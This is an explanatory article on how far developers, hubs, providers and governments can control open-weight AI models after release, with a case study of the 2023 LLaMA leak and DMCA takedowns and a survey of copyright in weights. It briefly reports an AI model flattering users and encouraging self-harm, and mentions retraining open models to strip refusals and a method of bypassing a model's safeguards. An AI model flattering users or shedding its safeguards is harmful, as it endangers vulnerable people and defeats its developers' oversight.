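# Control over open-weight AI models after release

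## What publishing weights gives away and what remains

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of the control it would have over a model on its own servers. It cannot see who uses a copy, correct a fault in it or switch it off. Developers, the websites that host model files, the companies that run models for paying customers, and governments can still affect how easily a new user gets a copy. How much they can affect this depends mostly on where the copies are.

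### What a download contains

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network. Training adjusts them, and afterward they determine how the model turns an input into an output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, and a size of 60.8 GiB, or about 65 gigabytes. The size follows almost directly from the number of parameters. OpenAI stores about 114.7 billion of them at 4.25 bits each, which takes roughly 57 GiB, and the other 2.1 billion add about 4 GiB if they take the common 16 bits each. Training the model took 2.1 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips, but the result fits on a 128-gigabyte USB stick.

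A typical download also includes a few small files: a configuration file with the number and shape of the network's layers, a tokenizer (the table used to cut text into the units a model works on), a licence and some documentation. It usually doesn't include the training data or training code. For that reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks prepared with help from more than 100 experts, calls most such releases "open-weight" rather than "open source".

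The user then needs a program to run the model, and several free ones exist. The program loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers (gpt-oss-120b has 36). The result is a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Everything this calculation needs is already on the user's machine, so the program never has to contact OpenAI, and OpenAI has no account or key to cancel. A developer could build an online check into its own software, but the user could load the same weights into other software.

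According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), running a model on one's own hardware keeps the same version available, with "no external dependencies", but outsiders can hardly monitor such a copy, if at all. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could retrain gpt-oss to get past its refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access afterwards. So OpenAI tried the attack itself before release, retraining the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Its internal safety group concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold.

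### How copies spread

Developers usually release an open-weight model on an official page at a hub, a website that hosts model files for download. Hugging Face is the best-known hub; ModelScope plays a similar role in China, and Civitai specialises in image generation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone at more than 3 million a month, though the number of users may differ.

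The files of any popular model spread from the official page in much the same ways. Some of the copying is automatic. Download software commonly keeps the files in a cache, a folder on the user's disk, so that the model can start next time without a network connection. Companies with automated build systems may store another copy of the weights in each packaged version of their products. Deleting the official page does not remove these copies, and the owner of a cache may not remember that it exists.

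Other people make new versions, often within days. They convert the weights to a different file format, or compress them by storing each number with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Then they upload the result under their own names. These files are called derivatives, as are models made by fine-tuning (further training on new data) or by merging two sets of weights. Derivatives make it harder to find and remove copies later. A hub can recognise an exact duplicate by its digital fingerprint, but conversion changes the bytes and therefore the fingerprint, so somebody has to recognise the model by its name, documentation or behaviour.

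A mirror is an unmodified copy hosted by someone other than the publisher, perhaps on a second hub or a university server. Users can also share the files as a torrent, in which each participant's computer passes pieces to the others. No central server holds the files, so no single company can delete them. Any of these copies can also end up on a private disk that is never online.

An inference provider runs a model on its own servers and sells access to the outputs. Its customers send text and get text back, but never hold the weights. If the provider drops the model, they lose access at once, just as they would with a closed model. They can then go to another provider, or run the model themselves if they can find the files and a machine with enough memory. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model's availability and its accessibility. A very large model can be free for anyone to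 download, but most people lack the hardware or the skill to run it, so they depend on a provider for access.

### When the developer keeps the weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model whose weights it had never published. Casper and colleagues recount that outside evaluators found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published four months later.

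A more drastic case came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which by its own account blocked the reported method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases.

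This control is crude, because customers whom the order did not concern also lost the model. But it covered everybody and took effect at once, and Anthropic could reverse it and add a fix for all users when it restored access. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same order could have closed the official download page and stopped American companies from serving the model, but copies downloaded in the three days before the order would have kept working.

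*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) observes that the developer of a closed model can, at least in theory, restrict or block access when it finds malicious use, and calls open release irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again. This is a fair argument for caution before release, but it doesn't settle what anyone can do afterwards.

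### The levers that remain

The simplest step for a developer is withdrawal, which means removing its own official download page. The developer can do this without anyone's consent, but it affects only that page. Any further step depends on someone else's decision or on the law.

| Lever | Who can use it | Copies it reaches | Copies it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub takedown | The hub's operator, under its own rules | Files on that hub, including derivatives that its staff identify | Other hubs, torrents, caches, private disks, providers' servers |
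| Copyright notice | Anyone who claims copyright in the weights | Copies on hubs and other hosts that comply with such notices | Private disks, torrents, hosts that ignore the notice |
| Licence termination | The developer, where the licence allows it | Copies held by identifiable users who broke the terms, mainly companies that fear a lawsuit | Copies of anonymous users; copies under an irrevocable licence |
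| Access gate | The developer or the hub, before download | Future downloads from the gated page | Copies already downloaded; ungated mirrors and derivatives |
| Request to a host | Developers, officials, campaigners, customers | Whatever the host stores or runs and agrees to drop | Hosts that refuse; copies that users run themselves |
| Government order | An authority with power over the developer, hub or provider | Copies at companies within its jurisdiction | Foreign hosts, torrents and, in practice, private disks |

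How thorough a takedown is depends on how well the hub searches for copies and how willing it is to act. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that the hub had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up.

The developer's own two legal tools, copyright notices and licence termination, both depend on conditions that may not hold. A copyright notice works because American law shields a host from liability if it promptly removes material that a copyright holder complains about, which gives the host a reason to comply without examining the claim closely. But the notice depends on someone owning a copyright in the weights, and whether anyone does is unsettled. Whether the developer can terminate a licence depends on the licence's original terms. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence (one that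 allows redistribution on few conditions) whose copyright grant is irrevocable, so OpenAI cannot withdraw that grant from users who comply with the terms. A use-restricted licence, which forbids listed uses and usually ends when a user breaks the terms, gives the developer more control. Even then, termination withdraws the user's permission but does not remove the file. Tse and colleagues also note that the original conditions do not reliably survive when people re-upload derivatives to a hub.

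An access gate requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval before they download the weights. Unlike the other levers, it works only on people who do not yet have the file. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), developers need to vet each user only once, but access agreements often do little to prevent unauthorised use or distribution. A single approved user can set up a mirror that lets others download the weights without passing through the gate.

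A developer can also restrict access at first to delay the irreversible step of publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues, three of whom contributed on behalf of the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own interface, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Z.AI could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights, but afterwards it had no more control over them than anyone else.

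Requests and orders both work on companies that have an address, customers and something to lose. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main points of control left once weights are public, because they can still check identities and monitor usage. A government can turn a request into an obligation, but only for those within its power. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic had an ideal chokepoint, since a single company controlled the weights and could suspend access for every user, including those who reached Fable 5 through other companies' cloud platforms. A published model has no equivalent. An order can reach the few large hubs and providers that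 offer the model, but it mostly cannot reach the unknown number of disks that hold copies.

### Two claims about irreversibility

Bengio and colleagues state flatly in their summary that released weights "cannot be recalled". They make two claims in their fuller discussion, and the evidence for each is of quite different quality.

The first claim is that no one can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of all existing copies. The earlier edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), makes the same claim and adds that no one can ensure that existing copies receive safety updates. The first claim needs little experimental support, because erasing a model would require finding every cache, mirror and disk that holds it, and anyone with a missed copy could distribute it again. An obscure model might disappear if its developer withdrew it within an hour, but the developer could not make this happen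 if even one downloader refused to delete their copy, and could not check that it had happened.

The second claim is that hubs can still make a model harder to get. Bengio and colleagues write that when a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub removes a model, some people will struggle to find a copy, and that this is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". Motivated users can still get the model if somebody has rehosted it or kept a copy. The support for the barrier is thin, since Bengio and colleagues cite one reference and give no figure for how many people it stops. Casper and colleagues also hold that ending service can make a model much less accessible, and they cite earlier work rather than a measurement. They stress how difficult it is to track the spread of open-weight models, which partly explains why numbers are scarce.

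The two claims are compatible. Residual access is the share of earlier or would-be users who can still obtain and run a model after a withdrawal or takedown. The first claim is that nobody can guarantee zero residual access, and the second is that a takedown can bring it below 100%. Both claims would hold whether a takedown left 95% of users with access or 5%, and nothing else in the report's discussion rules out either figure, but the difference matters for policy.

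Where a model falls in that range probably depends on who does the difficult work. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, who can modify a model themselves. An ordinary user who wants a model without safeguards can download one that a more capable group has already modified and uploaded. Removing that upload could stop the user entirely while barely affecting the group that made it. But if the user can find another copy within a minute through a search engine, the removal stops neither the user nor the group.

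## Meta's takedown notices after the LLaMA leak of 2023

In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models. Meta had never offered LLaMA for general download, so it had no public page to withdraw. It cut off a download link on its own server, but anything further depended on getting other companies to act, so it sent copyright complaints to two sites that were helping people get copies.

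### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and Wagner and Bass (2023) reported the launch the same day in *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race with a new offering*. The public couldn't use the model. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for access if they accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta approved applicants case by case and sent them a download link. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It beat GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, on all 20 tasks in a comparison, and many people outside the approved group wanted it.

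About a week later, a user posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. Love (2023), in *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, dates the post to Thursday 2 March, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday 3 March. Someone then proposed on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA that the company add the torrent link next to its application form to save bandwidth. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

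### A script on GitHub

Programmers use GitHub to store and share code in project folders called repositories. By 5 March, a repository called llama-dl offered a faster way to get LLaMA than the torrent. Its owner was Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who wrote as shawwn. In *llama-dl*, the repository's description page, he explained that it contained a script, a set of commands that downloaded the weights from a server elsewhere. None of the weights, which totalled about 235 gigabytes for the four models, were stored on GitHub.

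Presser had found the server more or less by accident. He told the story to The Verge in an interview on 6 March and later published the interview as shawwn. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download, so he got impatient and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to whoever leaked the model, and it still worked. Presser announced this on Twitter, and Meta shut the link off within two hours.

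Meta could act that quickly because the link led to files it controlled. But Presser already had the weights. In 90 minutes he put a copy on R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and changed the script to fetch the files from there. He chose R2 because it charges nothing for downloads, whereas other services might have billed him thousands of dollars for a popular model. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he guessed that thousands of people had downloaded LLaMA as a result.

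The complaint to GitHub followed on 20 March, about two weeks after the repository appeared. The notice is preserved in a mirror of GitHub's public archive of the notices it receives. Meta (2023), acting through the brand-protection company OpSec Online, named LLaMA as the protected work and llama-dl as the place of infringement. It asked GitHub to end access and take action against the account holder. Meta did not mention a script or say where the weights actually were. Parts of the notice look like a form letter for pirated films, referring to "streaming" and to who may "exhibit" Meta's property.

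GitHub responded to Meta's notice by disabling a network of 403 repositories, including llama-dl. A network is a repository and its forks, which are copies that other users make under their own accounts. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, forks normally stay up when the original is taken down, because their owners may have changed them. But if a network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them, provided the claimant declares that they have reviewed a representative number and believe that all or most infringe to the same extent. Meta's notice included that declaration word for word. The 403 repositories equal about 2% of the 20,517 projects in TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024), if that total counts forks.

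The takedown was less thorough than the figure of 403 disabled forks suggests. The forks were presumably copies of the script, which directed users to the weights, so disabling them did not remove the weights themselves. Meta addressed the notice only to GitHub, whereas a notice to Cloudflare would have targeted the files.

Users had also uploaded copies to Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal there too. Hugging Face handled the request much less mechanically than GitHub did. A staff member, osanseviero, announced the request in *Legal issue(s)*, a public post on one project's page, said that Hugging Face was investigating, and invited the project's owner and Meta to comment, preferably in public. A user later complained that the post's link to a discussion at a second LLaMA repository was dead. That repository had probably been deleted by then, but it is unclear whether its owner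 or Hugging Face deleted it.

### How notice and takedown works

The procedure Meta used at GitHub comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, and is set out in section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. Section 512 protects hosts against copyright claims, each of which GitHub notes can carry statutory damages of up to $150,000, but only if the host meets several conditions. The host must not know of the infringement, or must act quickly once it does. It must not profit directly from infringement that it could control. It must also designate an agent for complaints, have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and promptly remove material when it receives a valid notice.

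In a takedown notice, the claimant must identify the copyrighted work and tell the host which material to remove and where to find it. They must also sign the notice, give contact details, and state that the notice is accurate and that they believe in good faith that the use is unauthorised. They don't have to provide evidence that a copyright exists. A notice can also be valid when the host only links to the files, because section 512 has a parallel rule for services that link users to infringing material.

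A host that removes material in good faith after a takedown notice generally isn't liable to the uploader, even if the material turns out to be lawful. A host that refuses doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its protection from liability and must win on the merits if the claimant sues. GitHub checks little beyond whether a notice meets the minimum requirements. If the notice covers only part of a repository, GitHub gives the owner about one business day to change it. GitHub skips this step when a notice covers the whole repository, as Meta's did.

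Meta's claim against llama-dl had obvious weak points. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns claimants that data and web addresses are generally not copyrightable, and a web address was the most valuable thing in Presser's repository. It was also unsettled whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights themselves. But GitHub leaves such questions to the two parties and their lawyers.

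The host must promptly tell the uploader about the removal. The uploader can then file a counter-notice, which asks more of them than the original notice asked of the claimant:

| Requirement | Takedown notice | Counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The copyrighted work, and the location of the material | The material, and its location before the removal |
| Good-faith belief | The owner, its agent or the law does not authorise the use | The host removed the material because of a mistake or misidentification |
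| Under penalty of perjury | The sender's authority to act for the rights owner | The good-faith belief itself |
| Personal details | Enough for the host to contact the sender | Name, address and telephone number |
| Exposure to a lawsuit | No equivalent requirement | Consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and to accept the claimant's legal papers |

The host forwards the counter-notice to the claimant, so an anonymous uploader who wants their files back must reveal their name and address to the company that complained. An uploader who doesn't file a counter-notice may still lose their anonymity, because the claimant can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the host to identify them.

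The host must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after it receives the counter-notice, unless it first hears that the claimant has sued for a court order against the uploader. A host that restores the material on this schedule keeps its protection. A claimant can therefore get a repository taken down with a form letter, but has to sue to keep it down if the owner objects.

Under the same law, anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation, either that something infringes or that the host removed it by mistake, owes damages and legal fees to those injured by it. This is probably a weak check on notices about model weights, because a company that sincerely believes it owns a copyright in its weights isn't knowingly misrepresenting anything, even if a court later decides that it has no copyright in them.

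### Presser's counter-notice

According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, a news digest that relays an article by Kali Hays in Business Insider, Presser filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action. This account is second-hand and has no dates. The statutory wait of 10 to 14 business days would alone have kept the repository offline for at least two weeks, although GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* omits the word "business".

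Meta might have let the matter drop because suing would have risked a ruling that weights have no copyright, and even a victory would have removed only a script. Presser had also predicted on the repository's page that Meta would damage its reputation in machine learning if it went after people for using something it advertised as open source.

The digest mentions only the one user. Under section 512, users file counter-notices for their own material, so the owners of the other 402 repositories would have had to file their own. Doing so would have meant giving Meta their home addresses, which was hardly worth it for a copy of somebody else's script.

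### Why the torrent had no host

Notice and takedown works when one party stores a file on behalf of another, which nobody does for a torrent. The link that people shared was a short line of text, consisting mainly of a digital fingerprint of the files, which a torrent program uses to find other computers that have them. Everyone who downloads the model also helps distribute it for as long as they leave the program running.

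Meta could have complained to several parties, but none of them was a hosting service. The people sharing the files could be liable for infringement if copyright covered the weights. But they weren't storing anything for customers, so section 512 offered them no protection in exchange for removing the files, and Meta would have had to pursue them one at a time, in whatever countries they lived. Their internet providers only transmitted the data, and section 512 protects such companies without requiring them to remove anything on notice, although they too need a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Some torrents rely on a tracker, a server that helps participants find one another, but it doesn't store any part of the files, and most torrent programs can find other participants without it.

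Meta could have used takedown notices to have the link removed from search engines and forums, which would have made the torrent harder to find. But anyone could have posted the link somewhere else, and the computers already connected would have gone on sharing. A torrent disappears when people lose interest and stop sharing complete copies, but in March 2023 interest in LLaMA was growing.

Presser's own figures give a rough idea of how much the loss of llama-dl slowed new users. His script, running on a server in Chicago, downloaded all the weights in 98 minutes, and on 4 March he estimated that the torrent would take about six hours. For someone who already knew how to use a torrent, the takedown therefore added a little over four hours of unattended downloading. It was a bigger obstacle for someone who had never used one. Presser wrote on the repository's page, "The torrent isn't going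 anywhere," and expected the takedown to have no lasting effect.

### Results before Llama 2

By the time Meta wrote to GitHub, hobbyists were already running LLaMA at home. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described the model running on consumer hardware on 11 March. The next day somebody got it working on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. A software engineer turned the 13-billion-parameter version into a chatbot for the messaging service Discord, and users prompted it into producing hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reports the engineer's claim that he had downloaded the weights legitimately. If so, removing every leaked copy would not have affected his.

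Some people did hold back. Researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and kept its weights private while they discussed the matter with Meta. But they announced Alpaca in mid-March, a week before the GitHub notice, so the notice cannot explain their caution. The non-commercial licence explains it better, and seems to have made businesses cautious too. Willison expected LLaMA to remain mostly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed the terms. Even Presser, who was giving the weights away, warned his users to expect to hear from Meta's lawyers if they started charging for access.

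Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position. He told CyberScoop that the model was still relatively closed to the general public, but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". The notices could only sharpen this contrast, since the less effort people were willing to make, the more the notices hindered them. Those people would have included some careless or half-hearted wrongdoers, but the record doesn't show how many.

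Three months after the leak, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter, included in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), they described LLaMA as available to anyone in the world without monitoring. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to track the model's spread, and whether it had sent any takedown notices. They wrote that such models, once released, would always be available to bad actors, and they did not ask Meta to get the weights back.

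Residual access can't be calculated without download counts for the torrent and the Cloudflare copy. It was probably close to 100% throughout for anyone who could install a torrent program. The notices made LLaMA less convenient to get for a few weeks, and perhaps signalled to companies that Meta took its licence seriously.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for general download. In a letter to the US Copyright Office, Meta (2024) later described the model's license terms as a "bespoke open-source style license". Anyone who wanted a Llama model could now get a newer one from Meta, with permission for most commercial uses, so they had little reason to look for the leaked one.

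## Whether copyright protects model weights

GitHub disabled Presser's script without checking whether Meta owned a copyright in LLaMA's weights, and Meta never took the question to court. A developer that did sue would have to prove that it owns a copyright in its weights, and in the United States it would probably fail. Authors and publishers whose books and songs went into the training data do own copyrights in those works, but they would have to show that the weights contain a copy.

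### The argument against protection

Training starts from random numbers. A program feeds text to the network, measures how badly the network predicts each next piece, and calculates for every weight how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

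The program repeats this many times. OpenAI's engineers chose the text, the step size and the shape of gpt-oss-120b, but they didn't choose the values of its parameters.

Model weights fit badly with US copyright, which protects only the work of human authors. The best-known case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said an AI system had made autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026), which leaves the refusal in place but isn't a ruling on the merits. Because Thaler had claimed no creative part in the picture, the case did not settle how much human input would have been enough, which is the harder question for weights.

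Copyright requires creativity, and effort or money can't substitute for it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in its alphabetical listings, however much work it had put into collecting them. Under that rule, the cost of training a model doesn't help its developer claim copyright in the weights.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply these principles to weights and conclude that copyright probably doesn't protect them in most cases. They start from the Copyright Office's comparison between prompting an image generator and commissioning an artist. In both cases, a person describes what they want, and the generator or artist decides how to carry it out. Henderson and Lemley think a developer has no more control over its weights than a prompter has over the image, and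 perhaps less. A developer can, for instance, gather texts with a certain political slant and train the model until its answers lean that way, but the training process still determines the values of the weights.

Their second argument is about function. US copyright doesn't cover procedures, processes, systems or methods of operation, and courts have refused to protect the purely functional parts of software. Weights seem purely functional too. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) makes a similar argument under EU law. The EU's top court has held that a component isn't original if its technical function dictates how it is expressed, and a weight can only be expressed as a number.

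A model's function does not fully determine its list of weights. An engineer can swap two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, and get a model that computes exactly the same thing with its weights in a different order. But this does little for the developer's copyright claim, because the random starting values, rather than anyone's creative choices, determined which of the equivalent lists training produced.

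### The argument for protection

Developers' best precedent is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). The Supreme Court held that a photograph can have an author, even though a camera makes the image mechanically, because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light. A developer's staff similarly select and filter the data, design the network, and often write example answers that shape how the model responds. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices amount to authorship of the weights.

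Photography is an imperfect comparison because the Copyright Office expects a human to have had creative control over a work and to have "actually formed" its traditional elements. A photographer can point to a shadow in the print that their lamp produced, but a developer would struggle to name an element of the weights that its staff formed in this sense.

Compiled software is another promising analogy. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Hardly anyone can read object code, but a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying it infringes copyright. People who mirror a model also copy a long string of unreadable numbers in full. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is protected because a human wrote the source code behind it, and training has no equivalent of that source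 code. A developer might answer that the training data is the source code and training is the compiler, but other people own most of that data.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer could claim much copyright in its dataset as a collection. US law protects a creative selection or arrangement of material, even if the person who selected it doesn't own the individual items. But taking everything that can be scraped from the internet isn't a creative selection, and most of the filtering is automatic. At best, the developer could claim its deliberate decisions about what to leave out, and it would still have to show that these decisions survive in the weights.

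Henderson and Lemley also consider an indirect way to claim copyright protection for weights. A developer could write its own text, train the model until it memorises the text, and then argue that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. They call this technically dubious and doubt that an AI company would try it in court, because authors who sue AI companies make the same argument. A small developer that has trained only on material it owns might not share that concern.

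The developer's most secure copyright is in the documentation and some human-written code that typically accompany the weights. But someone who hosts a mirror of the repository can delete these files, keep the weights and run the model with other software. Henderson and Lemley expect that others could lawfully write a compatible program even if a developer published weights that only its own program could read.

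No US court has considered any of this, so "probably unprotected" is a prediction by scholars, though a fairly widely shared one. Kluwer Copyright Blog and Henderson and Lemley both cite the researchers Hao-Yun Chen, Peter Slowinski and Begoña Gonzalez Otero, who had already questioned copyright protection for models in Europe.

### Database rights, the UK rule and trade secrets

The United States has no special right in AI systems, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). It also has no general right in databases, but the EU does. Under a 1996 directive, whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Kluwer Copyright Blog describes this right as a strong candidate for protecting weights, because it doesn't require creativity, which is the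 main problem with using copyright.

The EU's database right may not cover model weights. The Database Directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can access individually. An entry in a telephone directory is useful on its own, but a single model weight is not. The EU's top court also held in a 2004 case about horse-racing data that only money spent on collecting existing data counts toward qualifying for the right. Training creates the weights, so money spent on it wouldn't count under that rule. The right is also mostly limited to makers based in the EU, so the French developer Mistral might be able to use it, while Meta and DeepSeek probably couldn't.

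British law appears more favourable to developers because it has an unusual rule for works that a computer generates without a human author. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for such a work as its author, which fits a company that sets up a training run. But the rule applies only to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and the company would still have to persuade a judge that a file of weights is one of these and that it is original even though no human created it.

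In the United States and the EU, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a model that runs only on its developer's servers meet both conditions. If the developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses this protection for them, but it can still protect training data and methods it has kept secret.

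Under trade secret law, the person who leaked LLaMA could have been liable for breaking Meta's confidence, and so perhaps could early recipients who knew where the file came from. But once thousands of strangers had the torrent, it would have been hard to call the weights a secret. Meta also couldn't have based the takedown notice it sent to GitHub on trade secrecy, because such notices cover only copyright.

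### What a model keeps of its training data

The strongest copyright claims over a model may therefore belong to people who had nothing to do with making it. A novelist's claim, for example, depends on whether the weights contain a copy of the novel, not on who authored the weights.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the most careful answer for US law, and that answer differs from book to book. (Lemley also co-wrote *The Mirage*. He has represented defendants, including Meta, in several of the lawsuits he discusses, but had no clients as of July 2026.) The paper relies on experiments in which Lemley, Cooper and others tried to extract books from models, usually by giving a model a short passage and checking whether it continued word for word. When given 50 tokens from anywhere in *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* or *1984*, Meta's open-weight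 Llama 3.1 70B had a better than 95% chance of reproducing the next 50 exactly. Lemley and Cooper could get it to generate all or much of such works almost verbatim. They didn't find the same degree of memorisation in the largest of the leaked LLaMA models.

The novel *Sandman Slim* is at the other extreme. Many models trained on works like it reproduce no significant part of them, even after thousands or tens of thousands of attempts.

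The hard cases lie in between, where a model produces a passage perhaps once in 1,000 tries. The researchers measured how likely a model was to produce passages from books it couldn't have seen, such as sequels published after its training. The probabilities ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶, so a one-in-1,000 passage is at least ten trillion times more likely than a chance match. The model has clearly retained something, but it isn't obvious that this amounts to a copy in law.

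Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stably enough that someone can perceive or reproduce the work from it. Lemley and Cooper compare two ways of looking at hard cases, such as a model that outputs a memorised passage once in 1,000 random samples. A word processor can produce any book ever written, but nobody would say that it contains those books, since the user has to type them in. If the model assembles the other 999 outputs on the spot, one might say that it assembles the thousandth too, rather than containing it. On the other hand, the memorised passage can be thousands of times more probable than any single alternative, in which case a program that searches for the most probable continuation may return it every time.

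They tentatively predict that US courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Llama 3.1 70B would then contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, and each author would need separate evidence for each model. The boundary would also keep moving, because better extraction methods keep finding passages that earlier ones missed.

The Copyright Office takes a broader view in the third part of its report on AI, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. According to Lemley and Cooper's summary, the Office holds that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is a fixed copy too. They point out that the Office had no case law to support this. An author could quote the report in a notice or a complaint, but a judge wouldn't have to follow it.

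US judges have so far ruled on a cruder theory, that a model infringes every work it was trained on. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors claimed that the LLaMA models were themselves infringing derivative works (adaptations, such as a translation or a film) because they couldn't function without the expression in the authors' books. The judge dismissed this claim in November 2023, calling it "nonsensical". A derivative work must be substantially similar to the original, and training a language model on a novel doesn't by itself make the two similar. Another California judge had dismissed a similar claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI* weeks earlier. These rulings still leave room for a claim by an author who can show that a particular model reproduces a particular book.

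### Getty and GEMA

In November 2025, two European courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a model contains the works it was trained on, and they reached opposite conclusions.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Getty Images, a photo agency, accused the model's developer, Stability AI, of copying millions of photographs to train it. Getty dropped its main claims by the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes this partly to evidence that all the training took place on servers outside the UK, where British copyright doesn't apply. Getty also dropped its complaint about the model's outputs, after Stability had agreed to block the relevant prompts.

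The remaining claim concerned the model itself. British law prohibits importing, possessing or distributing an "infringing copy" in certain circumstances, and Getty argued that the weights were one because they held its photographs in transformed form. BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion* describes Stability's argument that the weights encode statistical relationships and that nobody can turn them back into the original images. If Getty had won, its argument would also have applied to others who knowingly dealt in the weights commercially in Britain.

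Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim against Stability AI on 4 November. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains that she accepted that an infringing copy must at some time have contained or stored the work. She found that Stable Diffusion does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)", according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026.

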